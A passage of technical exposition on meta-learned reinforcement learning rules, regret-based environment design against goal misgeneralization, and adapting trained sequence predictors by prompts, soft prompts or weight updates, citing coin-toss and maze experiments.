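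Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, trained an update rule with GROOVE, a method that keeps a collection of randomly generated grid worlds and replays those with the highest regret. They measured regret as the shortfall from either the optimal policy or an agent trained with a hand-designed algorithm. The second measure gave better results on all four simplified Atari games used for testing. A grid world where a standard algorithm succeeds and the learned rule fails is probably one where the rule can still improve.

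GROOVE uses the same network as Learned Policy Gradient, which trains on random grid worlds, so comparing the two is a good test of how the choice of training problems affects the learned rule. Neither rule was trained on full Atari games, where GROOVE scored higher on 39 and lower on 17, with one tie. Both scored below the best hand-designed algorithms. Each regret measurement requires training an agent from start to finish, so the researchers trained GROOVE only on simple worlds that run quickly.

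### Finding rare problems

An adversary is most useful when the sampler can produce the important problems but rarely does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the policy "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

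Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a be the share of training mazes with cheese outside the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most a on average in training. Real searches stop within some distance ε of the optimum. If a is at most ε, such a search may return the corner policy, which fails if the cheese is usually elsewhere when the policy is used. If a search gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the policy it returns loses at most ε on average for any distribution over the same mazes. This guarantee assumes that the agent sees the whole maze. When something is hidden, the unavoidable regret must be added to ε.

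In the experiments, random sampling produced the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the training mazes had cheese away from the corner. Every method that chose mazes by regret still worked at 1%, and some worked at even lower shares. The most advanced method, which replayed high-regret mazes and edited them, was robust at every share above zero tested, down to one maze in 100,000, when given exact regrets. With no such mazes, it could succeed only if the edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

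Estimated regret is less dependable. In a third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the editing method did worse than random sampling when it estimated regret from the best result so far. High scores are rare in the important mazes, so the estimate missed how much better the mouse could do there. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that current estimates overlook challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. They propose a different estimate and a generator that receives feedback more often while it builds a level. Together these consistently outperformed earlier methods.

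Other researchers choose problems by different measures. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably, which requires no estimate of the best possible score. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that regret alone ignores whether a level is new to the agent, so they combine it with a measure of how unfamiliar the level's states and actions are. These measures help the agent learn, but they don't replace knowledge of the problems it will face, because a level that is unfamiliar or solved half the time may still be irrelevant to those problems.

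### Changing the rule after deployment

If the mismatch appears only when the rule is in use, the designer can adapt the finished rule by changing its weights or, without changing them, by feeding it a fixed *prompt* before each problem. In 2025, Genewein and colleagues tested both methods on their networks trained on coins with uniformly random biases. A prompt worked for a single coin with bias 0.2, but not for an even mixture of biases 0.2 and 0.8.

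For an ideal Bayesian predictor, some sufficiently long prompt will always identify a single problem, provided the training prior gave that problem a positive probability. A short prompt of real tosses leaves the predictor unsure of the coin's bias. After six tosses with one head, it gives another head a probability of 2/8, and one further head raises this to 3/9, whereas the forecast for a coin known to have bias 0.2 should stay at 0.2. No six-toss prompt was optimal. The networks reached the optimum only with a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that no real toss could produce, fed into the network just after its input layer.

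The mixture is harder because the network treats a prompt as evidence about a single coin. If the coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, one more head after five heads and five tails should raise the forecast probability of heads to 0.68, but the predictor trained on uniform biases forecasts 0.54. Soft prompts reduced this error but did not eliminate it, even when extended from 6 to 25 entries.

Updating all the weights solved the problem for both a recurrent network and a transformer. Adding a small correction to the transformer's weight matrices, which takes fewer computing resources, also worked. The networks stayed close to the optimum on sequences longer than the 50 tosses used for this extra training.

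Genewein and colleagues conclude that a prompt can select a skill the network learned in training, but cannot be expected to add a substantially new one. A skill would be substantially new if it required a different method of prediction. Predicting a coin whose exact bias never came up in training does not, because the network has already learned to predict coins with similar biases.

Changing the weights can make the network worse on its original problems, so the designer should keep a copy of the old weights. The extra training also used 256,000 sequences from the new source, and a designer who can generate that many could often repeat the whole search with a corrected prior instead.

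These experiments concern prediction, where the data arrive regardless of what the network forecasts. For a decision rule, neither the weights nor a prompt can be fitted to the reward from an untried machine until someone deliberately plays it and accepts the lost reward.
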